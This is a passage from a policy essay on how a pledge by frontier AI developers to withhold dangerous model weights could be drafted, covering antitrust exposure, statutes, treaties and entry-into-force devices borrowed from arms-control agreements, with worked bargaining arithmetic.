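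Alaga and Schuett expected that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but said they were not experts on it. Felstead is more doubtful, because when one company's model fails a test, the other companies have to stop work too. This objection is much weaker for a pledge on weights, because if J's model fails, J withholds its own weights and A can still publish whatever A's test results allow.

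Even if each of the ten signs separately with the auditor, the entry-into-force condition would still connect the contracts, because each takes effect only when the auditor holds the same contract from everyone in the Annex. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a retailer had persuaded leading toymakers, one by one, to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The toymakers would do so only if their competitors did too, and the retailer passed assurances between them. A federal appeals court upheld the finding that the toymakers had in effect agreed with one another. The list could therefore bring back the legal risk that separate contracts were meant to remove.

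A safer contract might depend on what is publicly available instead of on who has signed. A could promise the auditor to withhold a model until somebody publishes the weights of an equally dangerous one. A would then be responding to the market, as DeepSeek does with its relative tiers, and would not keep making a sacrifice that had become pointless. But A would still make that sacrifice until J published, and nothing in A's contract would stop J from publishing.

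An auditor could also make enforcement faster. As Alaga and Schuett point out, courts in many countries can seldom force a company to keep such a promise, so a developer could break it and pay the penalty. That is a serious weakness because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The contract could require J to obtain the auditor's approval and give thirty days' notice before publishing any frontier model, so that the auditor has time to seek an injunction.

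### What the agencies could promise

The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reduce the uncertainty by explaining which safety agreements they would not challenge. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that the agencies opened a joint inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026. In May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to cover AI safety and security specifically.

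The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have issued any by early December. In mid-November, the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection or fits existing law, so the question was evidently still open.

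The ten could meanwhile ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. ProMarket reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic the department quickly approved joint efforts by medical suppliers to speed up the production and distribution of protective equipment and medicines. Those suppliers were trying to increase supply, whereas the ten would be asking to withhold a product. Even with a letter, the department could sue later, and so could customers and state attorneys general.

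American officials have not been very receptive. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits. Another senior American official was less dismissive, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them. A pledge on weights would need a narrower exemption than a slowdown, but it would be easier to accuse of moat-digging if most of its members were closed developers.

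### A statute

An earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), argued that policymakers already have the tools to make cooperation safer. For a pause, however, Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at a given threshold, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. The same reasoning applies to a statute on weights. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, even one that would harm their rivals, so the ten could lawfully ask Congress for a rule they could not safely adopt among themselves.

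Congress could instead leave the pledge voluntary and reduce the penalties. American law already does this for joint research ventures that notify the government. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs usually recover only their actual loss. A similar law for safety pledges would remove two of the biggest risks for the ten without forcing anybody to join.

If a government banned the publication of model weights, a developer could argue that the ban is censorship, an objection it could not easily make to a contract it had signed. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitutional protection of free speech covers computer source code. It is unsettled whether that protection extends to model weights, which people cannot read the way programmers read code.

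An American statute would also leave out the developers that matter most for the pledge, unless other governments passed similar laws. Congress could make its rule conditional on those laws, but the condition would name governments instead of companies.

### States in place of companies

Under a treaty, each state would ratify and then require its own developers to withhold dangerous weights. Recent drafts and proposals for AI agreements between governments cover other subjects, mostly limits on training, but they indicate which states their drafters consider indispensable.

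*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to its commentary, no agreement would be viable without both countries. Yet the draft appears to contain no entry-into-force clause, although it schedules a review conference for three years after entry into force. The two states' power comes instead from the Executive Council, where they are the only initial members and must agree on every decision.

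A related draft gives individual states much less power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book on superintelligence, reserves five of fifteen council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council but lets a majority decide most questions. A single state can still block an amendment to the main text.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which states would have to pause a model's development if public safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. The duty to pause depends on a model's risks, not on which states have joined. To be effective, the treaty would need to include the United States and China, but the proposal sets no rule for entry into force.

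In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how such an agreement should end. He assumes that China and all NATO members sign, but does not make their signing a condition.

| Proposal | States it treats as essential or assumes will join | Who could block later decisions | Leaving or ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Either of them | Withdrawal with 12 months' notice |
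| Scholefield and colleagues | United States and China | Not specified | Not specified |
| Finke | NATO members and China | Any signatory, unless a chosen subset may decide | Ends after five years unless extended; withdrawal with four months' notice |

Turning Finke's assumption into a named-party list would be a mistake. The list would name 33 states: NATO's 32 members and China. If each were independently 95 per cent likely to ratify, the chance that all of them did would be about 18 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the United States and China alone. Most of the 33 have no developer that could publish a dangerous model. Drafters could apply the one-third test to states too, naming only those whose developers could spoil the agreement. France might then qualify because of Mistral.

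Finke's four-month notice period would be a poor fit for a pledge on model weights. He chose it because somebody has built a frontier data centre that quickly, and members would need time to respond if an outsider caught up. But a state could give notice as soon as one of its developers had trained a dangerous model, and the developer could publish the weights four months later. Twelve months would give defenders more time, but still not enough against a biological danger.

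### Who holds the veto when states are named

Beijing can already overrule Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, so a list of those four companies creates five possible vetoes. If Beijing were 80 per cent likely to agree, and each company were then independently 90 per cent likely to approve, the chance of completing the list would be about 52 per cent. The chance for a list naming only China would be 80 per cent, because the government can bind all four companies. Washington can also obstruct a list of companies by enforcing antitrust law. Naming the two states would therefore formalise the vetoes their governments already have in practice and remove the companies' vetoes.

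This would change J's bargaining position. Suppose G, H, I and J have the same home government, which considers only its companies' gains and losses. G, H and I gain 2 each from the pledge and J loses 2, so the government has a net gain of 4 and can ratify without paying J anything. If all four companies were like J, the government would have a net loss of 8 and could demand compensation. The other six developers gain 12, so a bargain would still be possible, and they would face one holdout instead of four competing to settle last. In either case, J would lose its veto but could still lobby its government not to ratify.

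A list of states would also need revising less often than a list of companies. A 2024 list that named China would already have covered Moonshot. But a list of states would fail if J moved to a country outside the treaty, so members would have to control the transfer of model weights abroad.

A treaty could also protect Chinese developers from antitrust claims in American courts. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices and limiting supply, and the makers replied that Chinese law required them to. A jury found against them in 2013, but a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2021, mainly out of respect for China's authority over its own companies. Developers that withheld weights on the Chinese government's orders could make the same argument, and it would be stronger if the United States had ratified the treaty that those orders carried out.

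Ratification would be much harder to get than a company board's approval. The United States can ratify a formal treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting consent, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. A list of only the United States and China would be far shorter than the test ban's Annex 2, but both states are on Annex 2 and neither has ratified.

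## Ways to keep the names and weaken the veto

Drafters can name developers in the Annex without giving each one a veto. The pledge could take effect before one or two of the named developers have joined, or its members could have the right to waive the requirement that a missing developer join. Governments proposed several such devices for the test ban. According to UNIDIR's history, most delegations expected the final clause to combine a list with some kind of waiver. The final clause contained only the list, but the discarded proposals are still useful for drafting a less strict clause.

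How much a looser clause would help the ten developers depends on *f*, the fraction of the safety benefit that remains if J stays out and publishes. By the one-third test, the other nine gain from starting without J only if *f* is above one third.

### Nearly all of the list

During the test-ban talks, the United States suggested that the treaty enter into force once 95 per cent of the listed states had ratified. Iran's draft treaty of February 1996 listed 68 states with past or present nuclear capabilities and required any 65 of them to ratify, which is 95 per cent of the list, rounded up. *Measuring social consensus* (2024), a paper that compares definitions of consensus, calls such a rule "unanimity minus a constant". It found no definitive example in practice, only an unsourced report that some larger clubs require two black balls instead of one to reject a candidate.

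The specimen clause could require approval from any nine of the ten developers. A count is safer than a percentage on such a short list, because 95 per cent of ten is 9.5, which rounds up to all ten.

If each of ten listed developers is independently 90 per cent likely to join, all ten will join about 35 per cent of the time, at least nine about 74 per cent, and at least eight about 93 per cent. Letting the pledge take effect with one developer missing would therefore avoid most of the failures that mergers, cautious lawyers and slow boards would cause if all ten had to join.

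Requiring slightly fewer than all the named parties helps much less when refusals are linked. In the earlier example of five pairs of close rivals, each unwilling company also keeps out its rival, so developers go missing two at a time. Requiring nine of the ten therefore leaves the chance of entry into force at 35 per cent, while requiring eight raises it to 76 per cent. The test ban has the same problem on a larger scale, since a 95 per cent rule would need 42 of the 44 states and only 35 have ratified.

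J is also more likely than the others to use the free place, because it loses by joining. If J is certain to refuse, all nine of the others must approve, so any one of them can again block the pledge. All nine approve only 39 per cent of the time, and when they do, the pledge starts without the developer whose absence does the most harm. Some delegates made a similar complaint about Iran's draft, because the three missing states could all have come from the eight that mattered most.

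### A short core and a number

Drafters can make it harder for J to use the free place by dividing the list. The IAEA's statute had a clause of this kind, reprinted in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette. Eighteen states had to ratify, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the five had a veto, but any three could block the statute together. A conference approved the statute in October 1956, and it came into force nine months later.

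Suppose G, H, I and J are the only developers that might publish dangerous weights. The pledge could require seven approvals, including at least three of those four. If each developer is 90 per cent likely to approve, the pledge has a 94 per cent chance of starting. Requiring all four would lower that chance to 66 per cent, but would prevent the pledge from starting while any of them is missing.

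A short core also makes each member's decision less dependent on what it believes about the rest. van Elteren and Kleshnina consider a party that can get *s* for certain by objecting to a proposal, or *b* if nobody objects. If it thinks that each of the other *N* − 1 parties will hold back with probability *q*, it does best to hold back when

*b* *q*^(*N* − 1) ≥ *s*.

Suppose a developer could extract a private concession worth 1 by blocking the pledge, but would get 2 if the pledge went ahead. If ten developers hold vetoes, it has reason not to block only if it thinks each of the other nine is at least 92.6 per cent likely not to block either. If four hold vetoes, 79.4 per cent is enough.

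The test ban treaty shows the limits of shortening a list. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, discusses ways round its entry-into-force clause in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019). He points out that 35 of the 44 listed states had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so requiring their ratification added little. If the list had named only the other nine, Egypt's and Iran's ratifications would not be needed, but those of the seven harder cases would still be missing today.

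A core can be defined by a criterion instead of a list of names. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) required twenty-two ratifications, including seventeen from any states with at least one reactor that had achieved a sustained chain reaction. A developers' pledge could similarly require approval from three companies that have published a model within twelve months of the frontier. Nobody would have to defend a list of names, and a new open developer could supply the third approval if J refused. However, J would then remain free to publish, as it would under the rule of three in four.

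Some draft AI treaties don't require ratification by a core group of parties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification by any state. Two states with no frontier developer could therefore bring it into force, even though it would not restrict anything either was likely to do.

### The waiver of Tlatelolco

An agreement can let each member decide which absences it will tolerate, instead of lowering the condition for everyone. The Latin American states did this in the 1967 treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Brazil and Argentina were then competing to acquire the technology for a bomb, and nobody could predict whether Cuba would join. Mexico, with help from United Nations lawyers, sought a treaty that could take effect anyway.

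The *Treaty of Tlatelolco* set stricter conditions for entry into force than the test ban did. Every state in the region had to ratify, and so did outside powers with territories there and all the nuclear-weapon states, through two protocols. Each member also needed an inspection agreement with the IAEA. But the treaty gives every signatory an "imprescriptible right to waive, wholly or in part" these requirements. A state that waives all of them is bound from the day it deposits its declaration. Once the treaty was in force for eleven states, they could set up its agency.

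The number of states using the waiver in the Latin American nuclear-free zone treaty reached eleven in 1969, according to OPANAL's own account, *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025). By 1989 the treaty was in force for twenty-three states, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*. Cuba ratified last, in 2002, so without the waiver the treaty would have bound no state for at least thirty-five years.

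The waiver alone did not bring in the most important holdouts. OPANAL credits amendments of the early 1990s, mainly to the inspection rules, with persuading Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Still, by then they had a working treaty to amend and join.

A developer's waiver could read: "This approval takes effect at once, whether or not J has approved." A to F could sign such a waiver on the first day, but this would change very little because they keep their weights private anyway. G, H and I might waive every name except J's. The depositary would then know whose approval each company was waiting for, which a complete list does not show.

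Two details would need changing. A state must give three months' notice to leave the Tlatelolco treaty, but it can revoke its waiver with immediate effect. A developer with that right could revoke its waiver and publish a model the same day. The members would also need to reach some minimum number, like Tlatelolco's eleven, before they could pay for a shared testing body. Several delegations in Geneva objected on similar grounds to Australia's proposal to copy the Tlatelolco waiver in the test ban, because the ban depended on a common monitoring network, whereas Tlatelolco used separate agreements with the IAEA.

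### Waiver by conference, and what it does to J's price

The United States proposed that if the test ban was not in force two years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified could meet and agree to waive the requirement that the remaining listed states ratify, provided that all five nuclear-weapon states had ratified. Mexico called this condition "multi-hostage taking" because it gave each of the five a veto over the waiver. Australia dropped the condition in its February 1996 draft, which listed about 75 states and allowed those that had ratified to call a waiver conference at any time after the first two years.

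A waiver lets the nine developers go ahead without J if J demands a lot for its approval. Suppose that 60 per cent of the benefit survives without J. If the nine waive J's approval, each gets 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8, for a total of 7.2. With J they would get 18. J's membership is therefore worth 10.8 to them, so J can demand at most 10.8 instead of the full 18.

But the waiver also raises the minimum payment J will accept. Under the strict list, J gets nothing by staying out, so a payment of 2 covers its loss from joining. If the nine go ahead without J, it gains 1.8 in safety without restraining itself, so it needs 3.8 to join. If J and the nine then split the remaining surplus evenly, J receives 7.3, compared with 10 under the strict list.

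| Benefit that survives without J | What the nine gain by starting alone | Most J can ask | Least J will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third or less | Nothing | 18 | 2 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 12.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 15.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

In the bottom row, no payment would benefit both J and the other nine. J's business is worth more than the little safety its restraint would add, so the nine are better off leaving J out.

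Carlson asks whether starting a treaty without a particular state would increase or reduce the pressure on it to join. In this example it does both, because J loses most of its power to delay the others but also becomes a free rider with less reason to join. The members would have to make staying out disadvantageous, for example through the loss of posts and influence that American negotiators had in mind for the test ban.

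The number of parties that must approve a waiver matters almost as much as whether the pledge allows one. The test ban has no waiver clause, but Carlson argues that the states that have ratified it could still declare it in force among themselves, by a protocol or a resolution. He thinks they would need consensus, because entry into force would bind all of them and could not be imposed on a state that objected. Each of the 179 states that have ratified could therefore block an attempt to get round the vetoes of the named states that have not. If nine developers are each independently 90 per cent likely to favour a waiver, they agree unanimously 39 per cent of the time, but at least six of the nine agree 99 per cent of the time. A two-thirds rule is much easier to meet, but the drafters would have to write it into the pledge before anyone signs. The disadvantage is that a company such as G,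 which may have approved the pledge only because J would also have to approve it, could be outvoted.

### Ramaker's automatic start

On 20 June 1996 Ramaker offered the test-ban negotiators a formula that accommodated outvoted states and did not need anyone to call for a waiver. For the first five years, the treaty could enter into force only if every listed state ratified it. If some still had not, but at least 75 states had, the treaty would enter into force 180 days later unless one of the ratifying states asked for a conference. The conference could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority. A state that had ratified but disagreed could defer its membership until every state on the original list had ratified, or until it changed its mind.

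Johnson thinks a modified version might have succeeded if Ramaker had proposed it earlier. The test ban passed 75 ratifications long ago, so under this formula it would probably now be in force for most of the states that have ratified it.

Five years would be far too long for AI developers. A shorter version might be:

> If the Annex is incomplete six months after this pledge opens for signature, and seven developers have approved the pledge, the pledge enters into force thirty days later unless one of them requests a conference. The conference may bring the pledge into force by a two-thirds majority of those voting. A developer that votes against may defer its own obligations until the Annex is complete.

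If each of the ten companies has a 90 per cent chance of approving, at least seven approve about 99 per cent of the time. The formula adds a rule for silence to the plain numerical threshold, so the pledge starts without any listed company that does nothing.

The right to defer protects G, H and I, but all three may use it. If they do and J is missing, the pledge binds only A to F and doesn't change any company's behavior. The automatic start can also hurt the nine if *f* is below one third and they don't ask for a conference in time, because each will then lose more from restraint than it gains.

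### Provisional application

Austria proposed a more temporary arrangement for the test ban. If the treaty was not in force two years after the first ratification, the states that had ratified it could meet and decide whether to apply all or part of it among themselves. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states may apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it. The world's main trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, was applied this way for forty-seven years.

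The United States considered this inadequate and even dangerous. It argued that a provisional treaty would lack full legal force, so members could not force a suspected violator to accept an inspection. Other delegations asked whether a state that voted against provisional application would still have to take part.

Johnson's history includes a draft protocol that would apply the test ban provisionally to every state that had ratified it, unless the state opted out. A state that had only signed could opt in by notifying the depositary, without waiting for its parliament. Johnson meant the protocol as a last resort if one or two of the forty-four states were still holding out in about 2012.

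Applying the whole treaty would require a governing council, inspections and money, as well as consensus among the ratifying states, and Carlson did not think it realistic. Applying only Article I, the promise not to test, would require no council, inspections or money and would bind only the states that volunteered. He thought governments could start doing this within three to six months. He also considered formal declarations by individual states, which can be legally binding if a state makes them publicly and shows that it intends to be bound.

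Provisional application is more suitable when a pledge is waiting for slow companies than when it is waiting for a hostile one. Ten willing developers would take nearly 18 months on average to complete the Annex, and those that joined early could withhold dangerous weights in the meantime. A chief executive could opt in while the board was still deliberating. Like Carlson's narrower version, the arrangement could cover only paragraph 1 of the specimen, but developers would still need the agreed tests to know where the release line was.

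If J is the missing developer, the arithmetic is the same as for a waiver. The main difference is that members can usually leave more easily. Johnson's draft would let a state end its participation by notifying the depositary and stating which extraordinary events led it to do so. Developers would need a notice period as well.

### Waiting for one rival

Some delegations in Geneva suggested that a state could attach a condition to its ratification, so that the treaty would not bind it until "State X" had ratified too. Pakistan could have named India, and Egypt could have named Israel. Parliaments sometimes impose such conditions. The Russian parliament would not allow START II, a treaty on reducing nuclear arsenals, to take effect until the United States had completed its ratification.

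Developers that set personal conditions don't need a common list. G might write in its approval, "This approval binds G from the day J deposits its own." A, which has nothing to fear from J, could approve unconditionally.

The effect can be large when each company worries mainly about one competitor. If each company in the earlier example of five pairs is privately willing to join with a probability of 0.9, a pledge with a complete list binds all ten companies 35 per cent of the time and none otherwise, an average of 3.5 companies. If each company waits only for its own rival, the average is 8.1, because a refusal in one pair no longer affects the other four.

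An approval that depends on a rival's approval needs exact wording. If developer G's approval takes effect once developer J "is bound", and J's takes effect once G "is bound", neither might ever be bound, even though both had kept their word. They can avoid this by having each approval take effect once the other developer has deposited its own. For longer chains, the depositary could list every developer that has deposited an approval, remove any whose named rival is not on the list, and repeat until no more are removed. The pledge would bind the developers that remain.

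Chains are also the main weakness of personal conditions. If A waits for B, B for C and so on down to J, J's refusal frees all ten companies from the pledge, just as it would under a complete list. The same happens if the other nine all name J. Personal conditions weaken the veto only to the extent that companies fear different developers, and many may fear the same one in an industry where one open release reaches everyone.

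### Keeping the list current

Even with a looser condition, the names in the Annex can go out of date. The members could review the list on a set date, but the review clause has to work before the pledge is in force. Carlson explains that a treaty's amendment clause normally has no effect until the treaty is in force, which is why the states that have ratified the test ban can't simply amend Annex 2. Governments once got around this by changing the seabed-mining part of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention through a separate agreement before the convention entered into force. Drafters of a pledge could avoid the problem by stating that the review clause applies from the day of signature.

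At the review, the depositary could remove from the list any developer that had had no model near the frontier for a year. On the earlier assumption that each developer has a 10 per cent chance per year of losing its importance, about 8.5 of the ten would still matter after 18 months. If only those had to approve, the chance of completing the list would rise from 35 to about 41 per cent. The gain is modest, but the change would take the veto away from the developers with the least reason to hold one.

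Adding names is harder to justify. In a learning model by van Elteren and Kleshnina, small groups that had first learned to agree passed fewer proposals after admitting new members than when the founders continued alone. The result is exploratory, and newcomers in the model could object like any other member. It suggests letting new developers join the pledge without adding them to the Annex. But if a newcomer could undermine the pledge as thoroughly as J could, the members might reasonably want its approval before they start, even though listing it would let it demand concessions in return.

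Members could also use a review to decide whether the pledge should continue. Finke sees advantages in a fixed expiry date with a vote on extension, since everyone can tell whether an agreement has expired. But developers that expected the pledge to lapse could spend the last months preparing to speed up, and outsiders would know when to lobby. For a pledge on weights, a company could stockpile finished models and publish them the day after expiry. It would be safer to let the obligation continue unless members voted to end it, and to use the review only for the names and the release line.

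### A clause that ends the pledge when a name drops out

Under the specimen clause, the other nine stay bound even if J withdraws after entry into force. A lapse clause would free them if a listed developer withdrew or published a model above the release line.

The Tlatelolco treaty contains a mild version of this. If a new nuclear power arises after the treaty is in force for the whole region, members that have not waived the requirement concerning outside nuclear powers may ask to suspend the treaty for themselves until the new power accepts the relevant protocol. Members that do not ask remain bound.

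A lapse clause deters developers that value the pledge from breaking it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the benefit would survive if A alone broke its promise. A would get 2 by keeping the promise and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 by breaking it, so it would do better to break it. Under a lapse clause, A's breach would end the pledge for everyone and leave A with 0, so it would do better to comply.

J is different because, without a payment, it gets −2 while the pledge lasts and 0 once it ends, so it would prefer a lapse. If the nine had paid J 10 in advance, J would keep the money after a breach and be 2 better off than if the pledge had continued. The threat works on J only if the payments come in instalments that stop when the pledge ends.

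The clause also makes the pledge fragile. If each of the ten has a 5 per cent chance per year of leaving or breaking its promise, the pledge has only a 60 per cent chance of lasting a year. One company's bankruptcy could release the other nine from the pledge, even if they would rather continue. If 80 per cent of the benefit remains after J's breach, each of the nine still gains 1.4 by continuing, so an automatic lapse would lose them 12.6 in total. They would probably agree to start again without J, and J would expect this. Ending the pledge only after a second departure raises its chance of lasting a year to 91 per cent.

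Scher and colleagues deal with the same worry in the opposite way, by making their draft treaty difficult to leave. They assume that if one country leaves to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. During the twelve months' notice, a departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. A pledge on weights could adopt part of this approach by keeping a former member bound for every model it trained before it left.

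A narrower lapse clause may be the best compromise:

> If anyone publishes the weights of a model above the release line, members may publish models that are no more dangerous than that one according to the agreed tests. Paragraph 1 continues to apply to all other models.

This would end only the restraint that the release had made pointless. It would apply to releases by outsiders such as K and to breaches by members. But it would punish J very little, and a series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could raise the line until hardly any restraint remained.

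### When J's release destroys the whole benefit

All of these devices make J's absence less damaging to the others. In the hard case, *f* is zero, and the restraint of the other nine achieves nothing once J publishes.

| Rule | What happens if J refuses to join |
|---|---|
| Any nine of the ten | The pledge can start, and each of the nine then loses 1 |
| Seven, including three of G, H, I and J | The same, for each developer that loses 1 by restraint |
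| Individual waiver | Only companies that give up nothing use it |
| Waiver conference | The nine vote against starting |
| Ramaker's formula | The pledge starts unless a member asks for a conference |
| Provisional application | The nine decline to begin |
| Personal conditions | Everyone with something to lose names J |
| Review of the names | J still matters, so its name stays |
| Lapse clause | J's first release ends the pledge |

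Two of the looser rules leave the nine worse off than the complete list does, because they can bring into force a pledge that is certain to fail. Ramaker's formula can also do this if nobody objects in time. Under the others, J regains its veto in some form. J can still ask for anything from 2 to 18, and the nine have to get J to change its decision.

The other nine developers can pay J to join, and outside pressure can reduce the payment needed. Johnson suggested that countries selling nuclear supplies to India could make India's ratification of the test ban a condition of their contracts. J's largest customers, or a government that buys its services, could also insist that it join. If staying out would cost J business worth 1.5, the smallest payment it would accept would fall from 2 to 0.5. The nine could not safely organise such a boycott themselves, because antitrust law is especially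 strict about competitors combining against a rival.

The remaining possibility is a law in J's home country that forbids the release. It would apply whether or not J approved the pledge, so J could no longer use its approval to bargain with the other nine.
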